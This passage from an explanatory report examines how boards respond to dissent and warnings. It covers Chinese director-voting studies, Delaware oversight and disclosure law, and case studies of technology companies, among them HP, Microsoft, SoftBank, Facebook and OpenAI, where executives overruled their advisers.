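- Directors in their first term, who could still be reappointed, were about five percentage points less likely to dissent than colleagues in their second and final term.
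- Lawyers were the most likely to dissent, and chief executives or chairmen of other companies the least.
- Directors with a social tie to the company's leaders, such as a shared hometown or a former employer, dissented less.

The first-term result is good evidence that directors consider their own jobs when they vote. They have reason to, since their companies reappointed 44.6% of dissenters and 55.6% of the others. Jiang and colleagues found that dissenters later gained more seats elsewhere and were less likely to face penalties from regulators. However, *Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation?*, another study of Chinese companies, found that vigilant directors tended to lose directorships and got no reward in the long run. It suggests this is because many companies prefer lax directors. If so, the effect of dissent on a director's career depends on which companies are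 hiring. Fear of punishment may be a more consistent motive. *Directors' Incentives from Potential Penalties* found that Chinese directors became more likely to vote against management after a regulator penalized someone they knew from another board for negligence.

### Why counting votes misleads

In Jiang and colleagues' sample, 92% of the disputed proposals passed. Independent directors may still have more influence than this figure and the rarity of dissent suggest, because a chief executive who expects to lose a vote can withdraw or change the plan first.

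Suppose three boards each oversee a chief executive with ten bad ideas. The first board approves everything, so all ten pass without a dissenting vote. The second is known to object sometimes, so its chief executive drops eight and gets dissent on the other two. The third is so tough that its chief executive drops all ten. Only the second board's voting record shows any dissent, even though the third board deterred the most bad ideas.

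There is some evidence of this in the Chinese data. On any given proposal, first-term directors dissented less than their colleagues. When Jiang and colleagues compared different companies, the difference disappeared and even reversed slightly. They think management holds back its worst proposals when directors are prepared to oppose them. Management at a Chinese company has an extra reason to settle disagreements beforehand, because a recorded dissent almost always leads to a regulatory investigation.

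Boards have their own reasons to avoid a vote. Adams and Ferreira quote Joseph Bower, a writer on boards, who thought that formally outvoting a chief executive amounted to firing him. A director who believes that will try to talk him out of a plan, and will vote against him only when she is prepared to replace him. OpenAI's directors went straight to replacing their chief executive in 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with them.

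It's also hard to tell whether dissent helps a company. Share prices fell by an average of 2% to 2.6% around the announcement of a dissenting vote, and the companies borrowed less from banks afterwards. This doesn't mean that the dissenters did damage. Companies with dissent already had lower profits and more of the insider dealings that cheat outside shareholders, and investors and lenders learned something new from the vote. Likewise, a company that recovered after a dissent might have been about to recover anyway. Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach warn in a survey of research on boards that who sits on a board and what the board does are determined together, so a link between either of them and performance needn't be causal. Researchers studying who dissents can get around this problem by comparing directors who vote on the same proposal, but that comparison can't show what would have happened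 to the company if everyone had voted yes.

### Young companies run by their founders

Almost none of this evidence comes from private companies whose founders still run them, and some of it can't be applied there. Landier and colleagues count executives as independent if they joined before the chief executive took the job. If the founder has been chief executive from the start, nobody did, so no such company has independent executives by this measure. An executive's independence there has to come from something else, such as being a co-founder, having enough money to quit, or being someone every competitor wants to hire.

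The reasoning behind the measure carries over better. A founder whose researchers can leave within weeks has to persuade them that a project is worth their effort, and that should discipline his choice of research. It probably disciplines his spending less, because training a new model takes months of willing work from hundreds of people, while a data-center contract mostly takes a signature. A skeptical finance chief can be slow to raise the money, but that may not delay the deal for long if investors are eager.

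The friendly-boards model supports giving a founder a friendly board only if he values the directors' advice. Founders presumably care about control more than most hired managers do, and part-time directors of a company with new technology depend on them for nearly everything they know. Under those conditions the model recommends a friendly board, because shareholders benefit from the information the founder shares in return. If he thinks the directors have nothing to teach him, he won't share it, and the most he will accept is a board that would never stop him. The model also assumes that shareholders choose how friendly the board is. A founder who picks the directors himself has no reason to stop at the level of friendliness that is best for everyone else.

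Dissent is also less useful when nobody outside the company can see it. The disputed Chinese proposals usually passed, and the dissenters had most of their effect because shareholders, banks and regulators learned of the vote and reacted. A private company has no public share price to fall, and it normally doesn't publish its directors' votes. A director who loses a vote there may have her objection recorded in the minutes, but investors in the next funding round are unlikely to read it.

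## What does the law require of a board that has been warned?

If a contract ruins a company, its shareholders may sue the directors, and a director's recorded objection becomes evidence that the board knew the risk. Under Delaware law, which governs OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet, that evidence often helps the directors who outvoted her, because it shows that they heard the arguments against the contract before approving it. Delaware judges care more about whether directors informed themselves than whether they were right.

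### Selling a company in two hours

Courts start from the *business judgment rule*, a presumption that directors were informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. A shareholder who can't rebut the presumption normally loses, however badly the decision turned out.

The presumption failed in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), a case that involved a finance chief's warning. In 1980 Jerome Van Gorkom, the chief executive of the railcar-leasing company Trans Union, was close to retirement and arranged to sell the company to the investor Jay Pritzker for $55 a share, almost $18 above the market price. Van Gorkom proposed the price himself, based on what a buyer could finance with borrowed money, and never worked out what the company was worth. Justice Horsey recounts in the opinion that Van Gorkom told his senior managers about the offer an hour before the board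 met, and that nearly all of them opposed it. Donald Romans, the finance chief, thought the price was too low and criticized the timing, the tax consequences and terms that would discourage other bidders.

The directors heard a milder version. Romans told them that $55 was "in the range of a fair price", though "at the beginning of the range", and that his studies were not a valuation. Van Gorkom spoke for twenty minutes without mentioning that the price was his idea. The directors had no documents to study, and approved the sale after about two hours. Van Gorkom signed the agreement that evening at a party for the opening of the Chicago Lyric Opera, though neither he nor any other director had read it.

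The Delaware Supreme Court held that the directors had been grossly negligent. They hadn't found out where the price came from or what the company was worth, and no emergency forced them to hurry. The court didn't require them to agree with Romans. If they had spent a few weeks on a proper valuation, they could probably have accepted the same $55 over his objections.

It isn't clear that Romans was right about the price. When Trans Union later looked for other buyers, General Electric's credit company refused to bid unless Trans Union first canceled its agreement with Pritzker, which Pritzker wouldn't allow. This supports what Romans said about the terms, but it also means nobody properly tested the price.

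In 1986 Delaware made such cases much harder to win by letting a company's charter exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness, even gross negligence, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Since 2022 a charter can also protect senior officers, but not against claims by the company itself or by shareholders suing on its behalf.

*Marchner v. Riley* (Will, 2026) shows how much difference a charter can make. In 2023 the financial firm B. Riley joined a $2.6 billion buyout of Franchise Group, an owner of retail chains. According to the shareholder who sued, co-chief executive Bryant Riley showed the board projections from January. Three days before the meeting, Franchise Group had supplied new projections with expected earnings nearly 30% lower, but a director who had taken part in the deal talks didn't mention them. The board met for just over an hour and approved the deal in writing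 the next day. B. Riley eventually wrote off about $490 million.

This sounds a lot like Trans Union, although B. Riley was making an investment, not selling itself. But B. Riley's charter protected its directors from claims of carelessness, so the shareholder needed evidence of disloyalty or bad faith. Vice Chancellor Will of the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, found none and dismissed the case.

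The judge dismissed the lawsuit before trial, which is common. The claim belonged to the company, so the shareholder had to either ask the board to sue or give specific reasons why at least half of the directors couldn't consider the request impartially. He therefore needed detailed evidence before he could use a lawsuit to look for more.

### Rejecting the experts

Under section 141(e), in the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on what the company's officers tell them. The protection also covers reliance on outside experts if the company chose the expert with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe that the subject is within the expert's competence.

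The statute doesn't mention directors who reject expert advice. Suppose the finance chief forecasts revenue of 60 and a consulting firm forecasts 100. The board can invoke section 141(e) if it relies on the consultants' forecast in signing the data-center contract, but not if it signs only because the directors feel optimistic. In that case it still has the protection of the business judgment rule and usually the charter. A board that dislikes its finance chief's advice therefore has a legal reason to get a second opinion, which may improve the decision or may just produce a forecast the board likes better. Directors who went looking for a forecast they liked would have trouble claiming good faith.

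Trans Union's directors tried to defend themselves under section 141(e) and failed. The court held that a report must bear on the decision and deserve "good faith, not blind, reliance". Neither officer's report met that test, because Van Gorkom was describing an agreement he hadn't read, and Romans had studied what a buyer could borrow rather than what the company was worth. The section's phrase "fully protected" may also overstate the protection directors get. After a later case, *Rural Metro*, Skadden (2014) warned that the section leaves gaps even for conscientious directors.

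### The duty to watch for wrongdoing

Because a charter can't excuse bad faith, shareholders often try to show that directors knowingly neglected their *oversight duty*, the duty to set up ways of hearing about serious wrongdoing and to respond to signs of it. Lawyers call these Caremark claims, after a 1996 case about a health-care company accused of paying doctors for referrals. Chancellor William Allen, who decided the case, called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court held that a plaintiff must show either that the directors "utterly failed" to set up any reporting system or that they had one and consciously failed to monitor it.

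The first kind of claim gained force with *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), which concerned Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. According to the complaint, managers knew about positive tests for listeria, but the board had no food-safety committee and no regular reports on the subject. The test results never reached the directors, so they hadn't overruled anybody. The Delaware Supreme Court still let the claim proceed, because a board must at least try to set up a system for hearing about a risk so central to the business.

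The trial in the case did not end until March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) still described the directors as very likely to win. Another oversight case, an $8 billion claim against Meta's directors and officers, had gone to trial in July 2025, and the parties settled on the second day. According to a post on a Columbia Law School blog, it was perhaps the first such trial against a director of a public company.

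Boeing's directors faced the same kind of claim after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. According to Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026), the Court of Chancery let the case against them continue in 2021 because no board committee was responsible for airplane safety and the board received no regular safety reports. The settlement brought the company $237.5 million and created an Aerospace Safety Committee. In January 2024 a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in flight, and shareholders sued again. By then the safety committee was meeting about nine times a year, so the shareholders couldn't claim that the board heard nothing about safety. They instead devoted 95 pages to the warnings that the committee and the board had received.

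Vice Chancellor Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, dismissed the new case in August. Her opinion is the most useful guide to what shareholders must show about a warning, or "red flag":

1. The directors actually received it. Boeing's board had read that the aviation regulator had sent letters of investigation, but the shareholders couldn't show that it knew what the relevant ones were about.
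2. It clearly pointed to lawbreaking or to some other serious harm to the company. Reports of inexperienced workers and frequent repairs were too general.
3. The directors consciously ignored it. A slow or unsuccessful response doesn't count as bad faith.
4. The harm that followed was closely connected to the warning.

If Zurn had ruled the other way, boards would have had a reason to ask for fewer safety reports, since each one could later be used against them. But the ruling also means that a board can receive many general warnings and do little about them. *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, a law firm's commentary in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the ruling as taking a narrower view of which claims can proceed than other recent decisions.

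### Warnings about money

The analyst's warning about the data-center contract would fail the second test, because signing a contract that loses money is legal. The leading case is *In re Citigroup* (2009). Shareholders argued that Citigroup's directors had ignored signs of trouble in the mortgage market before the bank lost billions on subprime loans. Chancellor William Chandler refused to treat this as a failure of oversight. He wrote that monitoring business risk is "fundamentally different" from monitoring for illegal conduct, and that a court can hardly ever tell in hindsight whether directors weighed a risk properly.

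In the B. Riley case, Will followed *Citigroup* and treated falling projections, downgraded debt and risky collateral as ordinary business risks that directors may accept. Zurn quoted an earlier judge who knew of no Delaware case imposing oversight liability for business risk alone, though he could imagine an extreme exception. A board may therefore lawfully reject a warning about spending or valuation, even if the warning is sound and the loss is very large.

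There is a decent argument for this rule. Shareholders can spread their money across many companies, and they generally want each company to take some risks. Directors who had to pay for failed investments themselves would approve very few. But the rule gives boards little legal reason to look for bad financial news. It also assumes a clearer line between business and legal risks than real companies have. Zurn repeated a line from an earlier case that business risks are "shades of gray" and legal ones "black and white", but a factory full of hurried, inexperienced workers is a business risk that can become a legal one.

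A company that overrules its finance chief also may not mislead its investors. If she has said that the cash will run out in eighteen months, and the chief executive tells investors that nobody inside has raised concerns, the company may be liable for that statement even though it was free to sign the contract. B. Riley's shareholders sued separately in federal court over what the company had told investors. In December 2025, a judge let claims against the company and Bryant Riley go forward.

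Judges are also less deferential if a founder is on both sides of a deal, for example when he sells another of his businesses to the company. A 2025 Delaware law made such deals easier to protect. Most are now protected if a committee of at least two disinterested directors learns the material facts, has the power to refuse, and approves the deal in good faith and without gross negligence. They are also protected if disinterested shareholders approve them in an uncoerced vote, or if they are proved fair. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld these provisions in February 2026, according to Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor* (2026). An adviser who thinks the founder is overcharging the company should therefore try to reach that committee.

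### Executives who keep things from the board

In January 2023, a ruling in a case about sexual harassment at McDonald's extended the oversight duty to officers. The defendant was the company's former head of human resources. Officers generally have to watch for wrongdoing in their own area and report it upwards. A second ruling, in March, dismissed the claims against the directors, who had responded to the problem once they learned of it.

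Mondaq's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case* reports on a later case involving the drug maker Teligent. The court let claims proceed against the chief executive and the chief scientist, who had allegedly failed to tell the board about problems with drug regulators. It dismissed the claims against the finance chief, who had allegedly kept quiet about the cost of fixing those problems, because complying with drug regulations wasn't part of the finance job.

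The Teligent court also held that a board can't leave management to decide whether and when to report on legal compliance, as Mondaq explains. No oversight case imposes the same requirement for forecasts. A chief executive who cuts the pessimistic revenue figures from a presentation doesn't by that act alone make the board's reporting system unlawful. The chief executive may have breached their own duties, since an officer isn't supposed to mislead the board, but the board would normally have to decide to sue.

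Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026), in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*, found that as of May no Delaware court had decided a claim that a board failed to oversee AI risk. A frontier developer whose board had no way of hearing about safety would probably be in trouble under *Marchand*. If the board does hear, a researcher's warning is strongest when it is that the release would break a particular law. A warning that a legal release might hurt people has less force, unless the harm would also clearly be a disaster for the company.

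### What a public benefit corporation changes

Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation can act on that second kind of warning, but they should be able to explain how doing so eventually benefits shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation can openly accept lower profits to protect other people, because balancing those interests is part of their job.

Directors who have been warned still have to inform themselves. They risk losing the protection that Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* gives to balancing decisions if they refuse to look at the safety team's findings, but they can keep it if they read the findings and release the model anyway. Even a failure to balance doesn't count as bad faith or disloyalty for purposes of the charter's protection against damages, unless the directors have a conflict of interest or the charter says otherwise. Directors can therefore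 usually avoid paying damages, and a shareholder who sued would mostly be seeking a court order.

The suit would also have to satisfy the usual rules for suing on a company's behalf, on top of the minimum shareholding.

### Finding the warning afterwards

Before suing, a shareholder can demand to inspect company records under section 220 of Delaware's corporation law. Minutes and board papers have long been fairly easy to get. Courts had also increasingly ordered companies to hand over directors' emails and messages among officers and employees, according to Mayer Brown (2025).

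The 2025 law cut back what shareholders can inspect. Cooley's *Delaware Amends Section 220* (2025) lists the records now normally available to them, including board minutes, materials given to the board in connection with its actions, annual financial statements and directors' independence questionnaires. Emails between a finance chief and a chief executive aren't on the list. To get anything else, a shareholder must show a "compelling need" and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific records are necessary.

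The new rules make it hardest to find the warnings that never reached the board. If the finance chief's forecast of 60 was in the papers for the meeting that approved the contract, a shareholder with a proper purpose can probably get it. But if the chief executive removed it before the meeting, it may survive only in emails, and the shareholder has to show a compelling need for documents that she has never seen and may not know exist.

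If a company keeps no minutes, a court can order it to produce whatever records serve the same function. The first ruling on the new rules, *Moran v. Unation*, came in December 2025 and involved a former chief executive who was also the largest outside shareholder. Reed Smith's *Delaware Court of Chancery Interprets Senate Bill 21's Amended Books and Records* recounts his claim that the chairman had withheld information about the company's finances even from him. The company didn't defend the case, and the court gave him minutes, board papers, tax returns and valuation records.

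Shareholders still don't need much of a reason to demand company records. *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) calls the "proper purpose" requirement a low bar. Barnard's *Delaware Supreme Court Signals Flexibility in Section 220 Actions* describes a 3–2 ruling that added some flexibility in a dispute over confidentially sourced material and evidence that emerged after the demand. The ruling could matter at AI companies, where a press report based on unnamed insiders is often the first sign of a disagreement.

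### Announcing a departure

Federal rules require listed companies to disclose some disagreements with directors. If a director resigns or refuses to stand for re-election because of a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices, and an executive officer knows that is the reason, the company must describe the disagreement on Form 8-K. This notice to the Securities and Exchange Commission is normally due within four business days. The company must attach any letter the director has written about the matter. The director can also reply to the company's account, and the company must file that reply too.

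A company that changes its auditor must report whether the auditor quit or was dismissed. It must also report any serious disagreements they had about accounting, disclosure or the scope of the audit during the last two financial years or since. The auditor then writes a letter stating whether it agrees with what the company reported. The rule doesn't cover disagreements about business judgment, such as an auditor's view that a ten-year contract is foolish.

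When a finance chief leaves, the company has to announce the departure but not the reason. A director can avoid the fuller disclosure by citing other commitments and not mentioning the disagreement, which may suit both the director and the company.

A private company with no reporting duties to the Commission doesn't have to file any of this. Large investors can negotiate for information or a board seat, but employees who own shares seldom can. A director who resigns in protest still owes the company confidentiality and can't publish the board papers, although whistleblower laws protect some reports to the authorities. Form 8-K duties begin when the company becomes subject to federal reporting, usually when it goes public. If a finance chief or director objects to the listing and leaves before it happens, the company won't file a Form 8-K about the departure.

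## When technology companies overruled their advisers, who turned out to be right?

A Delaware judge rarely has to decide whether the adviser a board rejected was right, but the company usually finds out. The best-known cases at technology companies go both ways:

| Decision | Who objected | What became of the objection | How it looks now |
|---|---|---|---|
| HP buys Autonomy (2011) | Finance chief | Overruled | Right |
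| Microsoft buys Nokia's phone business (2013) | Several directors and executives | Shrank the deal, then overruled | Right |
| SoftBank invests in WeWork (2017–18) | Staff, in 2014 | Overruled | Right |
| SoftBank plans to put in $16 billion more (2018) | The fund's main backers | Mostly followed | Right |
| Facebook refuses Yahoo's offer (2006) | Two of three directors, many employees | Overruled | Wrong |
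| Microsoft invests in OpenAI (2019) | Bill Gates | Overruled | Wrong about the money |
| Microsoft refuses OpenAI cheap computing (2017) | Cloud executives, who opposed the deal | Followed | Unclear |
| Intel declines a stake in OpenAI (2017–18) | Data-center unit, which disliked the terms | Followed | Wrong |

### HP and Autonomy

In August 2011 Hewlett-Packard agreed to pay about $11 billion for Autonomy, a British software company. HP's chief executive, Léo Apotheker, wanted to move the company towards software. In testimony reported by the trade magazine Computing, he described Autonomy as a "high-growth, high-margin, pure software company". His finance chief, Cathie Lesjak, thought 60% above the market price was far too much to pay. She decided in the early hours before a board vote to speak against the deal, and expected Apotheker to fire her for it, according to Treasury & Risk (2019).

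She told the directors, "I don't think we're ready. I think it's too expensive," according to someone in the room whom Fortune (2012) quoted. The board went ahead anyway. BloombergQuint reported that Apotheker later testified that she had "blindsided" him, and that she had supported the reasoning behind the deal but thought HP had better uses for its cash. He already knew she disliked the price, because she had tried to persuade him first, but he didn't expect her to tell the board.

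HP wrote off $8.8 billion of its Autonomy purchase about a year later and blamed fraud. In 2022 the High Court in London found that Autonomy's founder, Mike Lynch, and its finance chief had misled HP. An American jury cleared Lynch of criminal charges in 2024, shortly before he died. HP had claimed $5 billion in damages, but in July 2025 the court awarded just under £700 million. It called HP's claim substantially exaggerated, according to City AM's *Mike Lynch’s estate ordered to pay HP £700m following tech mogul’s death*. In March 2026 the judge added $236 million in interest, the Law Gazette reported. He also refused the estate permission to appeal, though it could still ask the Court of Appeal for permission.

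The damages come to less than a tenth of the price, so fraud doesn't explain most of the write-down. If it did, Lesjak would have been right partly by luck, because she didn't suspect fraud. Instead, either HP overpaid even for the company it thought it was buying, or it damaged Autonomy afterwards, as Lynch's side maintains. Lesjak had warned that the price was too high and that HP wasn't ready, so she looks right in either case.

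Ray Lane, HP's chairman, also had doubts and suggested trying to get out of the deal after HP had announced it, according to *If Ray Lane hated HP’s Autonomy move so much, how did it happen?* (Darrow, 2015). Apotheker testified that he probably hadn't had time to read Autonomy's accounts. HP removed him before the purchase closed.

### Microsoft and Nokia's phones

Nokia's frightened middle managers had hidden software delays from senior executives, and by 2013 the company was making phones that ran Microsoft's Windows Phone. Microsoft's chief executive, Steve Ballmer, wanted to buy the phone business because he thought Windows Phone could never compete with the iPhone and Android without it. He also had a deadline, because Nokia's agreement to use Windows Phone was due to expire in February 2014, according to TechRadar's *Hard Nok life*.

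Ballmer polled his senior executives. Satya Nadella, who ran the cloud business, voted no because he thought it was too late to catch up, according to Business Insider's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he voted against Steve Ballmer's $7.6 billion Nokia mistake*. Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder and a director, didn't think a software company should make its own phones. The board rejected the first version of the deal as too expensive and complex, partly because it included a mapping business that Microsoft didn't need. Ballmer reportedly shouted at a board meeting in June that he couldn't be chief executive if he didn't get his way. Much of this comes from Bloomberg's unnamed sources, as summarized in FierceWireless' *Microsoft's Nadella, Gates and others initially opposed Nokia deal*.

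In September Microsoft agreed to buy the phone business, without the mapping business, for about $7.5 billion. It later wrote off almost the entire value, according to Fortune (2016). The directors' resistance did get Microsoft a smaller deal, an effect that a vote count wouldn't show. But the smaller deal didn't address Nadella's objection, which was about timing and applied at almost any price.

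### SoftBank and WeWork

WeWork leased office buildings and rented out desks in them. In 2014 staff at SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, considered investing but decided against it because they thought WeWork was an overvalued property company. Masayoshi Son, SoftBank's founder, then raised tens of billions of dollars for his Vision Fund. SoftBank put $4.4 billion into WeWork in 2017 and committed another $4 billion in 2018, according to Allwork.Space (2018).

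Late in 2018 Son planned to spend $16 billion more to take a majority stake in WeWork. The Saudi and Abu Dhabi state funds that backed him doubted both WeWork's valuation and its ability to survive a downturn. They already owned a lot of real estate and wanted the Vision Fund to stick to technology. Some investors also complained that Son could overrule the fund's executives and that its decisions were chaotic (Allwork.Space, 2019). Son, who said "We don't need efficiency right now" (Fortune, 2019), spent so much because he wanted companies to grow fast and win their markets.

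The two state funds blocked the $16 billion plan, and SoftBank invested $2 billion from outside the Vision Fund instead. In November 2019 SoftBank reported a $4.6 billion charge on WeWork and a $6.5 billion quarterly loss, according to the Los Angeles Times' *At SoftBank, blind spots threaten Masayoshi Son’s $100-billion Vision Fund* (2019). WeWork went bankrupt in 2023.

The staff and the backers had much the same doubts about WeWork, but Son needed the backers' money. The backers could protect only the money in the fund, however, and SoftBank still spent $9.5 billion rescuing WeWork in 2019 (Fortune, 2023).

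### Facebook and Yahoo

In the summer of 2006 Yahoo offered $1 billion for Facebook, a two-year-old college site with eight or nine million users, $30 million in revenue and no profit. Two of Facebook's three directors, the investors Peter Thiel and Jim Breyer, thought on balance that it should probably take the money. The third was Mark Zuckerberg, who was 22. According to Atlanta Black Star, Thiel recalled that Zuckerberg opened the meeting by calling it a formality, because they were "obviously not going to sell here". The two investors deferred to him.

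Other accounts make Zuckerberg sound much less certain. Dan Rosensweig, then Yahoo's chief operating officer, said in a talk that Zuckerberg had signed a letter agreeing to sell but didn't go through with it (Stanford eCorner's *Facebook Refused to Sell* (2010)). Yahoo's share price had fallen by about 20%, and Yahoo wanted to pay less. According to a book extract in ThePrint, Zuckerberg used this as an excuse to back out while his worried team urged him to accept. If Yahoo's shares had not fallen, Facebook might well have followed its advisers.

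Meta, as the company is now called, was worth $1.22 trillion in April 2024, according to Benzinga's *Mark Zuckerberg Didn't Sell Facebook For $1B But Would He Have Sold For $5T?* By that measure the advisers were wrong, since the company became worth more than a thousand times the offer, but it's harder to say that they advised badly. The offer was about 33 times Facebook's yearly revenue, and larger social networks were competing with the company. An employee whose savings were all in Facebook shares may also have been better off with a certain fortune than a small chance of an enormous one. Business Insider, citing a later book, reports that Zuckerberg's entire management team left in protest at his refusal, although at least two colleagues support him in ThePrint's extract.

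### Microsoft, Intel and OpenAI

In August 2017, Sam Altman, co-founder of what was then the nonprofit research lab OpenAI, asked Microsoft for far more computing power to train an AI system to beat professional players at the video game *Dota 2*. He put the cost at about $300 million at list prices, most of which OpenAI couldn't pay. Jason Zander, a cloud executive, told Nadella, by then Microsoft's chief executive, that the cost made the deal "a non-starter". Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, had visited OpenAI about a year earlier and seen no immediate breakthrough. These exchanges appear in Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026) and in GeekWire's account of court filings.

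Microsoft declined, and OpenAI took the project to Google. Zander had most feared that OpenAI would leave for Amazon and produce something important there. Instead, OpenAI returned to Microsoft within two years, so following his advice did little visible damage.

Reuters reported in 2024, citing unnamed people, that Intel could have bought 15% of OpenAI for $1 billion in 2017 or 2018. Bob Swan, Intel's chief executive, reportedly doubted that generative AI would reach the market soon enough to repay the investment, and the company's data-center unit didn't want to sell OpenAI hardware at cost. The unit's advice was costly, but Swan seems to have agreed with it, so this isn't a case of a leader giving way to an adviser.

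In 2018 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft like "a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", meaning interchangeable chips, but by 2019 he had changed his mind. That June he wrote to Nadella and Gates that he was "very, very worried" about Google's lead in training AI models. He and Nadella wanted to invest $1 billion in OpenAI because they thought its work on large language models was the most promising approach. Gates wanted Microsoft to build its own AI, according to Nadella's testimony. Nadella also recalled him saying, "you're going to burn this billion dollars" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says Bill Gates told him his big bet…*). The board approved the investment.

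Gates was wrong about the money. In October 2025 Microsoft's stake was worth about $135 billion, roughly ten times the $13 billion it had put in. Microsoft has also earned a great deal by selling computing to OpenAI, as Amy Hood, its finance chief, predicted in 2019 it would if OpenAI succeeded. OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). That is revenue, not profit, and it depends on OpenAI's ability to keep paying, which people inside OpenAI have disputed.

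It's less clear that Gates was wrong about building in-house. GeekWire's report from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI quotes Nadella as saying Microsoft was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI". He also said Microsoft had to divert scarce computing power from its own AI teams, and nobody knows what those teams would have built with it.

### How the cases come to light

Lesjak's objection became famous because the deal failed and HP went to court. If Autonomy had prospered, the public would probably never have heard about her speech. Thousands of finance chiefs have presumably opposed acquisitions that then went well, but few journalists have any reason to look for those cases. The doubts about OpenAI are unusual because lawsuits revealed private emails about a venture that succeeded. But GeekWire notes that the exhibits from Musk's case were a partial record, selected to support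 his claims.

People also retell these stories after they know how the decision turned out. Nadella's vote against buying Nokia's phone business became public in 2014, after he had become chief executive, and he described it in a book after the write-down, although the 2014 reporting said that he had later changed his mind and supported the deal. When a decision succeeds, the person who made it remembers how many people doubted him. The only source for Gates's remark about burning a billion dollars is the man who proved him wrong, speaking six years later.

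*Outcome bias* is the tendency to judge a decision by its result. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave students descriptions of medical decisions and gambles and their outcomes. The students understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had, but they still rated the thinking as better, or the person as more competent, when the result was good.

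The first of these experiments had only 20 participants, each of whom rated several versions. Aiyer and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated it with 692 people who did not each rate several versions, and found the bias again. Still, when outsiders can't see what a board knew, a bad result is some reason to suspect a bad decision, though it is weak evidence if the result depended heavily on chance.

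People may even anticipate outcome bias. Lewis and Simmons (2020) found that people are more motivated to improve their chances of success when those chances are already high, although raising them from 10% to 20% is worth as much as raising them from 80% to 90%. They suggested that people expect effort to look wasted if it ends in failure. If executives share this tendency, they will put too little work into checking their riskiest plans.

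### What an adviser is worth

A fairer test of an adviser would count all her warnings and all the times she raised no objection. Suppose a company considers 100 similar projects, each with a 30% chance of failure. A project gains $8 million if it succeeds and loses $10 million if it fails. If the company approves them all, it makes an average of $2.6 million per project (0.7 × $8 million − 0.3 × $10 million).

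Its finance chief isn't especially accurate. She warns about 80% of the projects that would fail, but also about 30% of those that would succeed:

| | Would fail | Would succeed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She warns | 24 | 21 | 45 |
| She doesn't warn | 6 | 49 | 55 |

After she gives a warning, the chance of failure is 24 ÷ 45, or 53%, so nearly half of her warnings are mistaken. Going ahead would still lose $1.6 million per project on average, so the company should stop every project she warns about. If it drops those 45 projects and approves the other 55, it makes 49 × 8 − 6 × 10 = $332 million, or $3.32 million for each of the original 100 projects. That is $0.72 million more per project than it would make by ignoring her warnings.

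An adviser who warns about everything gives the company no useful information. The chance of failure after his warning is still 30%, so the company should go ahead and will make the same $2.6 million as before. But if the company ignores both advisers and a journalist investigates only the 30 failures, the man who always objects will look better than the finance chief, because he predicted all 30 and the finance chief predicted 24.

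A company can also be right to overrule an adviser every time, even if the adviser knows something useful. With these gains and losses, a project is worth doing unless its chance of failure is above 44%. If the finance chief warned about half of the projects that would succeed, instead of 30%, a project she warned about would have a 41% chance of failure. Her warnings would no longer justify stopping a project, even though she would still catch 80% of the failures.

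The threshold also depends on how much success would pay. If a bet returns either ten times the stake or nothing, it's worth making unless the chance of failure is above 90%. Nadella could have been right to invest in OpenAI even if Gates was right in 2019 that it would probably burn the money. Nadella has said he didn't expect anything like a hundredfold return, and that the investment could just as easily have returned nothing. The same reasoning supports Zuckerberg's decision to turn down a sure $1 billion for a small chance of far more.

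The possibility of a huge return does little to justify Apotheker's or Ballmer's decision. A large, established business bought at a high price is very unlikely to return ten times the money, but it can lose nearly all of it, so a credible warning about the price should carry more weight. A long data-center contract can be even riskier. Microsoft could lose only the $1 billion it first invested in OpenAI, while a developer that signs for $6 billion a year over ten years owes $60 billion whether or not the customers arrive.

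## How have AI developers treated warnings about spending, valuation and going public?

By April 2026 OpenAI had committed more than $600 billion to future computing, according to Bisnow's *OpenAI's Slowing Growth Triggers Wall Street Data Center Jitters*. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, had reportedly told colleagues that the company might not be able to pay for it, and reportedly thought the company was rushing to go public. Friar and chief executive Sam Altman have both denied any rift, and most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information and The Wall Street Journal.

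### Reporting to someone else

Friar joined OpenAI in 2024 after running Nextdoor, a neighborhood social network. From August 2025 she reported to Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's chief executive of applications, rather than to Altman, according to *Things are getting weird on OpenAI’s leadership team* (Nusca, 2026). Simo, a former chief executive of the grocery-delivery company Instacart, was well qualified to assess a warning about money. But she ran the business side while Altman handled research and computing (Hinchliffe, 2026), so the largest bills came from a part of the company she didn't run.

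Simo went on medical leave in early April 2026. According to a memo described in Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026), the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, would move to special projects and report directly to Altman. Simo wrote that Lightcap was the company's "go-to for complex deals and investments". The executive who had to find the money for such deals had been reporting to someone other than Altman.

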